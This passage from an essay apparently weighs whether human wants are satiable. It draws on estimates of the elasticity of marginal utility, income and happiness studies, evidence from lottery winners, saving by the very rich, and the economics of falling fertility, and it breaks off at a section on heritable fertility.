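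People probably refuse small bets because of loss aversion: a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, whatever their wealth. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a refusal about how much someone would value a larger fortune.

The problem can also persist when the stakes are large. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2005 telephone survey that asked 278 Americans to choose between two hypothetical jobs. One guaranteed their present income for life, while the other offered an even chance of a rise or a cut. The answers implied an average η of 6.6 when the possible rise was a doubling of income, and 24.4 when it was 20 per cent. A person with an η of 24.4 would refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing 3 per cent of their income, however large the prize for winning.

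Kimball and colleagues conclude that the standard formula fails even for risks this large. The figure of 6.6 may also include some loss aversion, because the question still involves risking an income people already have. Chetty's evidence on working hours supports this reading, because if η is below 2, most of people's reluctance to take risks must come from something other than the declining value of extra money.

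### One number for several attitudes

Even perfect data would not make all these methods agree, because η has to describe attitudes to risk, inequality and the timing of consumption all at once. If your η is 2, you would be indifferent between keeping your income and taking an even chance of doubling it or losing a third of it. You would also think that $1,000 for one family does as much good as $4,000 for a family with twice the income. And when the reward for waiting goes up by 1 per cent, you would raise next year's consumption by half a per cent relative to this year's. Each of these attitudes is reasonable, but a person can have one without the others. For example, someone can dread risk and still be happy to live cheaply now in order to spend more later.

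Kimball and colleagues analysed a survey in which the same people answered questions about all of these. The question about the two families gave an average η between 2.3 and 3. The question about spending now or next year gave a median of only 0.6, far below what Havranek's collection of studies implies. Parents also said when they would help a grown-up child who had less to live on, and whether a tax subsidy would change their minds. Their answers implied the highest median, 13.2, but only 97 parents took part.

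People's answers seem to reflect real attitudes rather than carelessness, because they were consistent across similar questions. People who showed a high η on one question about risk usually did so on the other, with a correlation of 0.87, and the two sets of questions about families agreed almost as well. But the survey seems to have measured several different attitudes, since the correlation between risk and inequality was only about 0.3, and attitudes to spending over time had almost no connection with either.

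The question about families probably comes closest to what satiability means, since it asks how much difference money makes to people at different incomes. But it has its own distortions. People gave more weight to whichever family had an income like theirs, and Kimball and colleagues left out respondents who did not think $1,000 was worth more to a poor family than to a rich one. Some people may have chosen the poorer family because it seemed fairer, rather than because the money would do more good there. In *Specific egalitarianism*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2025) use two different techniques to measure aversion to inequality in England, and say that the best way to measure it is far from obvious.

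Moorhouse and MacAskill define their value scale with gambles, so risk aversion over large stakes is still relevant to it. But high risk aversion is not evidence that people would have little use for more consumption.

### Is η above 1?

The main estimates imply very different ceilings. The last column shows how much consumption would have to rise to move someone 90 per cent of the way from their present utility to the ceiling, if η stayed constant.

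| Evidence | Source | η | Value of an extra dollar to someone ten times as rich | Rise in consumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Chetty | 0.97 | 1/9 | no ceiling |
| Risk, economics studies | Elminejad and colleagues | about 1 | 1/10 | no ceiling |
| Happiness surveys | Layard and colleagues | 1.26 | 1/18 | 7,000-fold |
| Several British methods | Groom and Maddison | 1.5 | 1/32 | 100-fold |
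| Comparing two families | Kimball and colleagues | 2.3–3 | 1/200 to 1/1,000 | 3- to 6-fold |
| Saving by asset holders | Havranek | 2.5–3.3 | 1/300 to 1/2,000 | 3- to 5-fold |
| Risk, finance studies | Elminejad and colleagues | 2–7 | 1/100 to 1/10,000,000 | 1.5- to 10-fold |

η is probably above 1 at the incomes most people in rich countries have, and seems most likely to be between 1 and 2. More of the methods give estimates above 1 than below it. The main reason to doubt the lowest estimate is that people also work for status and for others, which suggests that η for their own consumption is higher. The estimates above 2 are less convincing because people's slow response to interest rates, their sense of fairness and their dislike of losses could each account for a good part of them.

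This conclusion is tentative. The confidence intervals that exclude 1 allow for chance variation in the data, but not for the possibility that governments never aimed at equal sacrifice or that people use happiness scales in unexpected ways. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that every available method needs strong and sometimes unrecognised assumptions, and that the weights governments give to different people's income must be a matter of judgement.

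The formula also assumes that η is the same for everyone, however rich. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) casts some doubt on this. Households in rich countries shift more of their consumption over time when returns change, and so do rich households and asset owners in studies of individuals. Under the standard formula, that means η is lower for them. Perhaps the difference arises because poor households can't postpone buying food or find it harder to borrow. But if η does fall as people get richer, and ends up below 1, there is no ceiling on the value of consumption, even though every survey of ordinary earners might show an η above 1.

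Even if η is constant, the height of the ceiling is very uncertain. To get 90 per cent of the way to it, a person would need about 500 times their present consumption if η is 1.37, the top of Layard and colleagues' confidence interval, and almost 2 million times if η is 1.16, the bottom.

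## What happens when people actually get far more money?

Ramsey used the word Bliss for the point at which a nation has everything it can enjoy. Two years later his friend John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), predicted that rich countries might be close to it in a hundred years. Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, such as warmth, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because the richer everyone gets, the more it takes to stand out. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn their energies to something other than making money.

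Keynes forecast that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in 2030 as in 1930, as long as there were no major wars and populations did not grow much. He thought a fifteen-hour working week would then be enough, and that people would want even that much work mainly because they would be restless with nothing to do.

### The fifteen-hour week

The forecast about income was roughly right, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in the world's population. Income per person is now about four and a half times its 1930 level in Britain, and between five and six times in the United States. Working hours have fallen much less than forecast. Full-time British workers worked about 47 hours a week around 1930 and work about 37 now, a rate of decline that would not bring the fifteen-hour week until after 2200.

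According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Unequal gains can't fully explain why hours stopped falling, because someone on an ordinary wage could now match the average living standard of 1930 by working roughly ten hours a week, and very few people try. Some would like shorter hours but can't find a good job that offers them, and people also take free time in other forms, such as longer education and retirement. Still, people have taken most of the gains from growth as goods and only a small part as shorter weeks, which is about what an η slightly above 1 would produce.

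The figures don't show which class of need the extra goods met. New goods can add to people's absolute needs, though Keynes wrote as if the list were fixed. Nobody in 1930 could buy antibiotics or a video call to a grandchild abroad, and people would value both even if no neighbour had them. The appeal of a house in the best street, however, depends partly on other streets being worse. The economist Dora Costa found that the worst-paid American workers had the longest working days in the 1890s, while by 1991 the best-paid did. If high earners had cut their hours once their needs were met, the change would have gone the other way. But high earners lose more pay by taking an hour off, and well-paid jobs are often interesting, so their long hours are weak evidence that they want ever more goods or status.

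### Does well-being stop rising with income?

If people still have needs that money can meet, those with more of it should feel better. For years the best-known finding was that they do, but only up to an income of about $75,000 a year. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported it in 2010, using a survey that asked Americans whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment or worry during much of the previous day. But people's ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising with income.

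In 2013, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked for an income above which people's life ratings stop rising, both within countries and between them, and found none. In 2018, the psychologist Andrew Jebb and colleagues found one in a poll covering most of the world. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used smartphones to survey people about how they felt at random moments of the day, and found no such point.

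Kahneman and Killingsworth worked together to find out why their results disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. The three published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023.

| Study | People | Measure | Where well-being levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Deaton | 450,000 US responses | Yes/no questions about yesterday's feelings | Between $60,000 and $90,000 |
| Kahneman and Deaton | Same | Rating of life as a whole | Nowhere |
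| Stevenson and Wolfers | Surveys in rich and poor countries | Ratings of life as a whole | Nowhere |
| Jebb and colleagues | 1.7 million people in 164 countries | Yes/no questions about yesterday's feelings | $60,000 to $75,000 |
| Jebb and colleagues | Same | Rating of life from 0 to 10 | $95,000 |
| Killingsworth | 33,391 employed US adults, 1.7 million reports | Sliding scale from "very bad" to "very good", at random moments | Nowhere |
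| Killingsworth and colleagues | Same | Same, with happy and unhappy people analysed separately | About $100,000, for the least happy 15 to 20 per cent only |

Much of the disagreement comes from the yes/no questions. Killingsworth points out that even the poorest people gave the most positive answer available over 70 per cent of the time, and the better off did so well over 80 per cent of the time. If people on $200,000 were happier than people on $100,000, most of them had no way to report it. On the sliding scale, only 5.5 per cent of answers were at the top.

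Killingsworth and colleagues compare the yes/no questions to a dementia test, which measures how impaired people are but not who is cleverest, because most healthy people get full marks. In the same way, Kahneman and Deaton had really measured unhappiness. The smartphone data confirmed that unhappiness stops falling at about $100,000. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose less than a fifth as steeply with income above that level as below it, and may not have risen at all. These people may have all they want of what money can buy and still be unhappy for reasons it doesn't relieve, such as bereavement or depression. For everyone else happiness continued to rise, and for the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

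Not every feeling improves with income. Akkiraju and Rao, in *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress* (2025), analysed answers from 2.05 million American adults and found that stress becomes less common as household income rises to about $63,000, and more common after that. So a higher income may bring both more life satisfaction and more stress, perhaps because higher-paying jobs are more stressful.

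The turning point that Jebb and colleagues found in life ratings is harder to dismiss as an artifact of measurement, because a scale from 0 to 10 leaves more room at the top than a yes-or-no question. But most studies have few respondents with incomes far above $95,000, so a slow rise can look like a plateau. On balance, the evidence is against a plateau at any income that ordinary surveys cover.

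### How little each extra dollar adds

Each extra dollar matters less as income rises, even if well-being never plateaus. Killingsworth, like Stevenson and Wolfers, compared well-being with the logarithm of income. A straight line on that scale means that every doubling of income goes with the same improvement in well-being, as at η = 1, so an extra $10,000 is worth about eight times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $200,000.

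The improvement is also small. Killingsworth and colleagues found that median happiness rose by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, a seventeenfold difference. If the trend continued, the next five points would take an income of about $4 million a year, the five after that about $70 million, and the five after that more than $1 billion. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income affected people's feelings about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

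Part of what money buys may be independence. Killingsworth asked people how much they felt in control of their lives, and their answers could account for 74 per cent of the link between income and how they felt. Higher income went mainly with fewer bad feelings below $80,000 and with more good feelings above it. If control over one's own life is the main benefit of money, that benefit should eventually run out, because someone who never needs to work again and can live where they like has little more independence to buy.

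### Asking millionaires

Very few people in these surveys were rich. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) therefore compared 33,269 Americans with two groups from earlier research, 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans and 2,129 millionaires. People on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 on a 7-point scale, while the wealthy rated theirs close to 6 (Knowledge at Wharton, *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*). People with incomes of about $100,000 averaged 4.6 (BNN Bloomberg, *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*, 2024). The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times as large as the gap between middle and low incomes.

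That result is striking, but it compares different surveys. The 2,129 millionaires evidently come from Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*. A market research company recruited them in 17 countries, and 70 per cent were men. Wealth made very little difference within this group. The researchers divided people into four wealth bands, from $1.5–2.9 million to $15 million or more, and average satisfaction in every band was between 5.79 and 5.97.

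Among ordinary Americans, a several-fold rise from a low income to $100,000 went with an increase of about half a point. Among the millionaires, a several-fold rise in wealth from the bottom band to the top went with an increase of less than a fifth of a point. If the effect of money were logarithmic at every level, the two increases should have been similar. Either the curve flattens faster than a logarithm among the rich, or much of the difference between the surveys comes from who took part and how they answered.

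In a second survey, Donnelly and colleagues asked 2,026 people with at least $1 million how much more wealth would move them one point up a 10-point happiness scale. About 37 per cent thought no increase would do it, which could mean that they had enough or that money was not what they lacked. Another 22 per cent said they would need to double their wealth. Among those further from the top of the scale, the most common answer for what would make them perfectly happy was ten times as much wealth as they had.

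The answers were much the same at every level of wealth. People with $1 million were about as likely as people with $10 million to want ten times as much. Their guesses were probably too hopeful, since people who had $10 million or more were at most about 0.3 points happier than people with $1 million to $2 million. This is what Easterlin would predict if people don't foresee that their wants will grow with their wealth.

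### Lottery winners

None of these surveys can show how much of the difference money causes. Lotteries provide better evidence because they hand out money at random. The first well-known study, by the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues in 1978, compared 22 winners of large prizes in Illinois with 22 people from the same areas and found no significant difference in happiness. Many people concluded that winners soon get used to their money and end up no happier than before. But a study this small could easily have missed a real effect.

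In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players who had the same chance of winning each prize, and published their analysis plan before seeing the answers. The invitation did not mention lotteries, so that winners would not feel obliged to say how happy the money had made them.

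A prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That effect is small, but the prize is equivalent to only about $6,000 a year for 20 years. The results imply that doubling a household's long-run income would raise its members' satisfaction by about half a point. The effect showed no sign of fading, even more than a decade after the win. Most of it seems to have come from people being happier with their finances.

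The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction, and could have been zero. Money made people judge their lives to be better, but may have done little for how they felt. The effect on life satisfaction was about what the usual comparison of richer and poorer people would predict. The effect on happiness was about a third of what that comparison would predict, which suggests that the link between income and feelings in ordinary surveys is mostly not caused by money. However, Lindqvist and colleagues studied moderate sums, and only eight respondents had won more than $1 million.

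Winners do not usually squander the money. In earlier research, the same economists found that Swedish winners spent their prizes slowly, put a good part into safe investments, and were still detectably wealthier well over ten years later.

They also worked a little less. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used the tax records of 90,731 Americans who had won at least $30,000. Their earnings fell by about 11 per cent. To see how people divided the money between goods and free time, the researchers spread each prize over the years in which the winner was likely to use it. For every extra dollar a year, households earned about 50 cents less and paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, which left them with 60 cents more to spend.

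The average American winner spent part of each extra dollar and used the rest to work less, which suggests they wanted both more goods and more free time. Winners from the poorest quarter spent most of the extra money, while those from the richest quarter used more of it to cut back on work. This is some evidence that people who already have plenty would rather have time than things.

Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings less than American winners did. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, describe the drop as modest and similar across ages, education levels and sexes. J-PAL's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Labor Supply?* puts it at 1,150 kronor a year for every 100,000 won, about half the American figure of $2.30 for every $100.

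Few of these prizes were large enough to live on. *New house, Audi, Jacuzzi (then back to work)* (Clark, 2012) reports a study of the 3,000 people who had become millionaires through Britain's National Lottery. It found that 59 per cent gave up work straight away and 19 per cent carried on. The winners had also made another 3,780 people millionaires by giving money to children, relatives and friends. The lottery commissioned the study and had an interest in cheerful stories, but the figures fit the idea that a few million pounds is enough for most people to stop trying to earn more. Many of them then want money for people close to them.

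### What the very rich do with the rest

Someone with $10 billion that earns 4 per cent a year after inflation would have to spend more than $1 million a day to stop getting richer. Warren Buffett promised in 2010 to give away more than 99 per cent of his wealth, and wrote that spending more than 1 per cent on himself and his family would not make them happier or better off.

Most of the rest is saved, in the sense that people leave it where it is. The economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes (2004) estimated that American households in the bottom fifth of incomes save less than 5 per cent of their income, while the top 5 per cent save more than 40 per cent. Company founders often hold nearly all their wealth as shares in their companies, and that wealth grows without any decision to save.

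Forbes scores the 400 richest Americans on the share of their fortunes they have given away so far. In recent years only about ten have given 20 per cent or more, and most have given less than 5 per cent. These scores don't count money that donors have put in their own foundations but not yet distributed, or anything they have promised to give when they die. Even so, a person who gives away 1 per cent of a fortune each year while it grows by 4 or 5 per cent will die much richer than they are now.

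*Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998), by the economist Christopher Carroll, examines why the very rich don't fit the standard economic model. In that model, people save in order to spend later, so they should use up most of their money before they die. The very rich spend far too little to do that. Emergencies can hardly explain their saving, since no hospital bill would use up $100 million. Saving for their children may not explain it either, since Carroll noted that rich old people without children do not seem to run down their wealth any faster.

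He concluded that the simplest explanation is that rich people want wealth for itself, or for the power and status that come with it. In his model, people get value both from what they consume over their lives, *c*, and from the wealth they still hold at the end, *w*:

U = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ) + (w + γ)^(1−α) / (1−α)

Here ρ is the η for consumption and α is the η for wealth, and Carroll assumes that ρ is larger. Because of the constant γ, someone with little money has no reason to hold wealth for its own sake. People divide their money so that the last dollar they spend is worth as much to them as the last dollar they keep, which gives w = c^(ρ/α) − γ.

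Suppose ρ is 2, α is 1 (so a logarithm replaces the second term) and γ is 100, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Then w = c² − 100. Someone with $10 million over their lifetime consumes all of it. Someone with $320 million consumes $20 million and keeps $300 million, and someone with $10 billion consumes $100 million and keeps $9.9 billion. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is similar to how the rich behave. Wealth plays much the same role here as moral goods did in the quasilinear formula.

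Estate records are a good test of whether people like to hold on to wealth. In *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007), Wojciech Kopczuk found that rich Americans who died after an illness of months or years left taxable estates 15 to 20 per cent smaller than those who died suddenly. Medical bills and lost earnings could not explain the difference. People seem to have rearranged their affairs to reduce the tax once they knew they were dying. So they cared who got their money, but had put off tax planning even though their heirs would have received considerably less if they had died suddenly. Kopczuk takes this to mean that they cared more about keeping their wealth while they were alive. Reluctance to think about death may also explain some of the delay.

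Founders may also keep a fortune because they want to keep running their company. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares, but special voting rights give him about 60 per cent of the votes. Shares like these make sense for someone who wants control more than money. Founders without them give up control when they sell shares to buy things or give to charity, so they may look greedy for wealth when they are holding on to their shares only to keep their job.

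Some people may also keep their money because they want nothing in particular. A fortune grows if its owner does nothing, and someone with no use for another billion has no pressing reason to get rid of it. Saving therefore shows that further consumption is worth very little to the very rich, but it is much weaker evidence that their appetite for wealth is unlimited. Carroll's explanation is most convincing for people who work hard, take risks or go to court to add to a fortune they could never spend. These people are unusual, since someone content with $5 million would probably have sold their company and retired before becoming a billionaire, so lottery winners are a better guide to what most people would do.

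### The wish to be ahead

Status is the part of Carroll's explanation closest to Keynes's relative needs. Economists call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on having more of it than others do. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to find out which goods are positional by asking 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one world, the respondent would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the other, the respondent would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. Prices were the same in both.

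About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead of others. But fewer than one in five chose two weeks of holiday while others had one over four weeks while others had eight. People seem to value free time mostly for how much they have, and income partly for how it compares with what others have.

People who chose to be ahead may have had practical reasons. If everyone else earned twice as much as they did, those others would get the best houses and school places, even if bread cost the same. The choice was also hypothetical, and many people probably overlooked that choosing to be ahead meant every other person would lose $175,000 a year. Anyone who noticed this and still chose to be ahead put their own rank far above other people's prosperity.

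A poll of over 90,000 people in 109 countries also suggests that rank matters. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown analysed it in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (2026). In 80 per cent of the countries, people's well-being was more strongly linked to their rank in the national income distribution than to their income itself. But rank probably isn't the only thing that matters. Stevenson and Wolfers found that people in rich countries are more satisfied on average than people in poor ones, and rank within a country can't explain that difference, because the average rank is the same in every country.

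This affects how to read all the evidence on individuals. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the logarithm of their own income plus the logarithm of the ratio between their income and the average. If their income alone doubles, both terms rise by the same amount. If everyone's income doubles, only the first term rises, so each person gains half as much. A researcher who compared rich and poor neighbours would expect economic growth to do twice as much good as it does. Lottery studies have the same problem, as Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge, because winners become richer both in absolute terms and relative to their neighbours.

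If people cared only about how much they had relative to others, growth would not make them more satisfied overall, yet they would go on competing. Two billionaires who each wanted to own the larger yacht, and had no better use for their money, would each spend all of a spare $1 billion, and one would win. If each had $1 trillion to spare, they would spend all of that too. The yachts would be far bigger, but one person would still win and the other would lose, so together they would be no more satisfied than before.

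Most people have other uses for money, which limits how much they will spend on a contest, but that limit weakens as they get richer. Suppose coming first always brings the same satisfaction, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption. Then the most a person will pay to come first is roughly proportional to c^η, as long as it is a small part of their income. At η = 1, someone ten times as rich will pay ten times as much. At η = 2, they will pay a hundred times as much, which is ten times as large a share of their income. So the faster other spending loses its value as people get richer, the more of their wealth they will spend on rivalry.

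Competing to come first can waste much of what winning is worth. Suppose two people would each pay up to $100 million to come first, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of their total spending. Each then does best by spending $25 million, and each has an even chance. If both had agreed to spend $1 million instead, their chances would have been the same and each would have saved $24 million. A tax on yachts could also reduce this waste, since it would make both yachts smaller without changing which was larger.

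People can also compete in more ways. A town with a chess club, a choir and a football team has more places at the top than a town where only money counts, and these contests need few resources. More people can be satisfied this way, but not everyone can win. However rich a society becomes, half of its members will still be below the median on any one measure, and those who mind will have a reason to want more.

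## Does falling fertility show that people do not want more people?

As their society got richer, the Americans in Easterlin's polls came to want more goods but hardly any more children.

This suggests an argument that the wish for more human beings is satiable. Richer people can afford more children than poorer people, yet they have fewer. If they wanted descendants without limit, they would spend some of their extra money on having more children. So they do not want unlimited descendants, and presumably they do not want an ever larger humanity either.

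Most people do want to raise only a few children, whatever they can afford. But falling fertility is poor evidence for this, because children cost richer parents more. It is also very weak evidence of how many people anyone wants to exist.

### How many children people have, and how many they want

The average woman had almost five children in 1950 and has about 2.2 today, according to Ritchie (2026), in *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level*. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself in rich countries. AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* puts the figure for the whole world nearer 2.2, because in poorer countries more girls die young and some parents abort female fetuses. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is probably below replacement in 2026, which no war or pandemic has ever brought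 about (Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). In 2024, countries with 68 per cent of the world's people had rates below 2.1, according to UN figures in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*

Women in poorer countries still have more children on the whole. World Bank data in FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for Low Income Countries* show 4.5 births per woman in 2022. The matching series show 2.6 for lower-middle-income countries in 2024 and 1.4 for high-income countries in 2023.

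Many people have fewer children than they would like. For its 2025 report, the United Nations Population Fund surveyed 14,000 people in 14 countries, and about one in five had not had, or did not expect to have, as many children as they wanted. Money was an obstacle for 39 per cent, ranging from 19 per cent in Sweden to 58 per cent in South Korea, which has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. The same report puts India's fertility rate at 1.9 births per woman (IANS, *India's population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate*, 2025).

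People have fewer children than they consider ideal, but the gap is small in absolute terms. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 how many children a family should ideally have, the average answer was 2.7, about one more than American women actually have, and hardly anyone says ten. If every couple had the family they called ideal, the population would grow in many countries where it is now set to shrink, but each couple would still want only a few children.

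### Why richer parents might have fewer children

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1960 that economists could analyse children much as they analyse cars or houses. If children are what economists call a normal good, people will want more of them as their incomes rise, as long as the price stays the same. Becker and others then pointed out that the price rises with parents' wages, because raising a child takes a lot of time, and an hour at home costs a surgeon far more in lost pay than it costs a cleaner.

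An invented couple shows how this can reduce births without any change in what people want. Each child takes up a fifth of one partner's working life, while the other partner always earns $40,000 a year. The couple always give up a fifth of what they could earn together in order to have children. (They would do this if the value of both consumption and children were logarithmic, with children counting a quarter as much.)

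| Full-time pay of the partner who raises the children | Joint income if both worked full-time | A fifth of that | Pay lost per child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | 5 |
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | 3 |
| $40,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | 2 |

The couple get richer and have fewer children, although they like children as much as ever. If they then won a lottery that paid $20,000 a year, a fifth of their possible income would rise from $16,000 to $20,000. A child would still cost $8,000, so they would want 2.5 children instead of 2.

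Lost pay can explain why births fell as women's pay caught up with men's, but it does not so easily explain why births fell when everyone's pay rose together. If both partners' pay doubled, the price of a child would double along with their income, and they would still have two. If η for consumption were above 1, as seems likely, they would want more than two, because the goods they gave up would matter less to them.

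Becker and Gregg Lewis added another mechanism in 1973. Parents choose how much to spend on each child as well as how many to have, and each choice affects the price of the other. If a couple have *n* children and spend *q* on each, one more child costs *q*, so another child becomes more expensive as spending per child rises. Giving every child an extra $1,000 costs *n* × $1,000, which is less for a smaller family.

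For example, a couple who spend 30 per cent of a lifetime income of $1 million on their children can have three at $100,000 each. If their income doubles and they come to think that a child needs $300,000, the same 30 per cent pays for only two.

This second mechanism gives less support to the idea that people want an unlimited number of children. The labour market sets the value of a parent's time, but parents largely choose what to spend on each child. The richer couple could have had six children at the old standard. They had two and spent more on each, which shows that they preferred this to a larger family. Some of this spending is hardly voluntary, though. South Korean parents pay for evening tutoring partly because other parents do, and a family that opted out would put its children at a disadvantage.

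### Do lottery winners have more children?

A lottery win makes people richer without raising their wages, so it separates the effect of having more money from the effect of forgoing higher wages to raise children. If people already have all the children they want, a win should not change how many they have.

In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Swedish lottery players aged 18 to 44 at the time of the draw. Each million kronor won (about $140,000) led to 0.033 more children per winner over the next ten years. The effect was clear only for men, who had 0.056 more. The estimate for women was also positive, but both it and the difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

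*The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025) used US tax records to follow more than 888,000 people aged 25 to 44 who had won at least $1,000 in a lottery. For every $100,000 won, the chance of having a baby in the following year rose by 0.4 percentage points. But over five years, winners had no more children than expected, and the results rule out an increase of more than 0.01 children per $100,000. The money seems to have let people have a child sooner. Most of the extra early births coincided with a marriage, and the parents were unusually likely to stay at home afterwards instead of working or studying.

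Bulman and colleagues found an increase in family size only among people who had won more than $1 million, and it was modest and only marginally significant. Small prizes might be a poor test, since $50,000 does not cover the cost of raising a child, but the prizes above $1 million averaged roughly ten times the estimated cost.

Cesarini and colleagues combined their results with an earlier version of the American study and a Taiwanese study. On average, each $100,000 in prizes led to about 0.01 more children within five years. They also describe an 1832 land lottery in Georgia, where the average winner received land worth about five years of a labourer's wages. Winners had 0.18 more children than losers over the next 18 years, a much larger effect than in any of the modern studies. Children were useful on a farm and large families were normal, so the number of children people want may depend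 heavily on the society they live in.

In the lottery studies, wealth itself made people want slightly more children, if anything, rather than fewer. But the studies also suggest that most people's wish for children is close to satisfied. An extra 100,000 kronor a year for 20 years would lift a typical Swedish household from the middle of the income distribution to near the top tenth. By the Swedish estimates, that money would lead to only about 0.05 more children per winner over ten years.

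Some of the Swedish effect might disappear if everyone became richer. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of the increase among men came from their spending more years married. A man might marry because he can now support a family, or because he has become richer than his rivals. General prosperity would lead more men to marry in the first case but not in the second, and the data are not enough to separate the two.

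### When the rich have more children

If high wages make children too expensive, people rich enough to pay for plenty of help should have larger families. Some evidence supports this. *The Economics of Fertility* (2023), a review by the economist Matthias Doepke and colleagues, found that the negative link between income and births has weakened in rich countries and in some cases reversed. Rich countries where more women work used to have fewer births but now tend to have more. Doepke and colleagues attribute much of the change to things that make it easier to combine a career with children, such as public childcare, flexible jobs and fathers who do their share.

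The demographer Martin Kolk added up the incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 over most of their working lives. Richer men had more children in every generation. Richer women had fewer children in the oldest generation and more in the youngest. Most of the pattern came from the high incomes of people with two to four children, so where richer people had more children, it was mainly because fewer of them had none or only one. Billionaires could hire staff to look after dozens of children, but very few have more than a handful.

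Differences between countries also fit the simple argument less well than they used to. AEI gives fertility rates of 1.06 for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey, all lower than in the much richer United States. Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Tokyo has a higher rate than Bogotá or Mexico City. According to a Chinese newspaper's summary of their paper, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect that very rich countries may end up with the highest birth rates in the world, though still below replacement (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026).

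Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that births have recently fallen most outside the rich world, and among women with little money or schooling. This is hard to reconcile with Becker's account, which ties falling fertility to the rising cost of parents' time, since an hour of a parent's time costs far less in Bogotá than in Tokyo. They argue that none of the usual explanations fits, and conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easier. Tastes may also have changed. If the number of children people want can fall within a generation for reasons unrelated to their income, it could presumably rise again.

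Biology and time also limit how many children people want. A couple who start at 32 have about ten years to have children, and each child needs attention that money cannot entirely replace. Someone who stayed young for 500 years might enjoy raising two children and want to do it again a century later. So the evidence supports a low ceiling on how many children most people want to raise at once or within a current lifespan, but it cannot show how many they would want to raise in a much longer life.

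### From raising a child to wanting people to exist

People have children because they want to love and look after them, to have company in old age, or to see something of themselves continue. They can have as much of this as they want with two children and still be glad that other people have children. Choosing to have a small family therefore does not usually mean wanting fewer people in the world.

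When people decide how many children to have, they are not deciding how large humanity should be. Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that the world's population would collapse without a plague or other disaster if people went on having families of the size that is now normal for most of humanity. If the whole world had the birth rate of today's high-income countries, each generation would be about 30 per cent smaller than the last, and after ten generations the population would be about 2 per cent of its present size. Many couples who stop at one child would be dismayed by such a decline.

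Small families do show that most people place a limited value on an additional life. If a couple thought that the existence of one more happy person mattered enormously, they would have a third child even if it meant a large sacrifice. Since most don't, they must value it less than what they would have to give up. But this limits only how much they value one extra person, and doesn't show whether the value of more people levels off as the population grows.

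Suppose a couple with two children values the existence of one more happy stranger at a ten-thousandth of the sacrifice a third child would require. They would not have a third child for that reason, so their family would be the same size as if they saw no value in additional people. But if the value is linear in the number of people, a billion more happy strangers would be worth 100,000 times as much to them as the sacrifice they refused to make.

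Sperm donation partly tests how much men want descendants, because it lets them have many without raising them. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, says he has more than 100 biological children through donating. Few men follow his example, which suggests that most have only a weak desire for descendants as such. But this doesn't show how large they want humanity to be. A clinic that lacks one donor can usually find another, so donating mostly changes who is born and has little effect on how many people are. Asking people directly is a better way to study what they think about the size of the population.

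### Will people who want more children take over?

Even if nearly everyone today wants a small family, people who want large ones will leave more descendants, and their children may share that preference. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, calculated how quickly this could raise birth rates.

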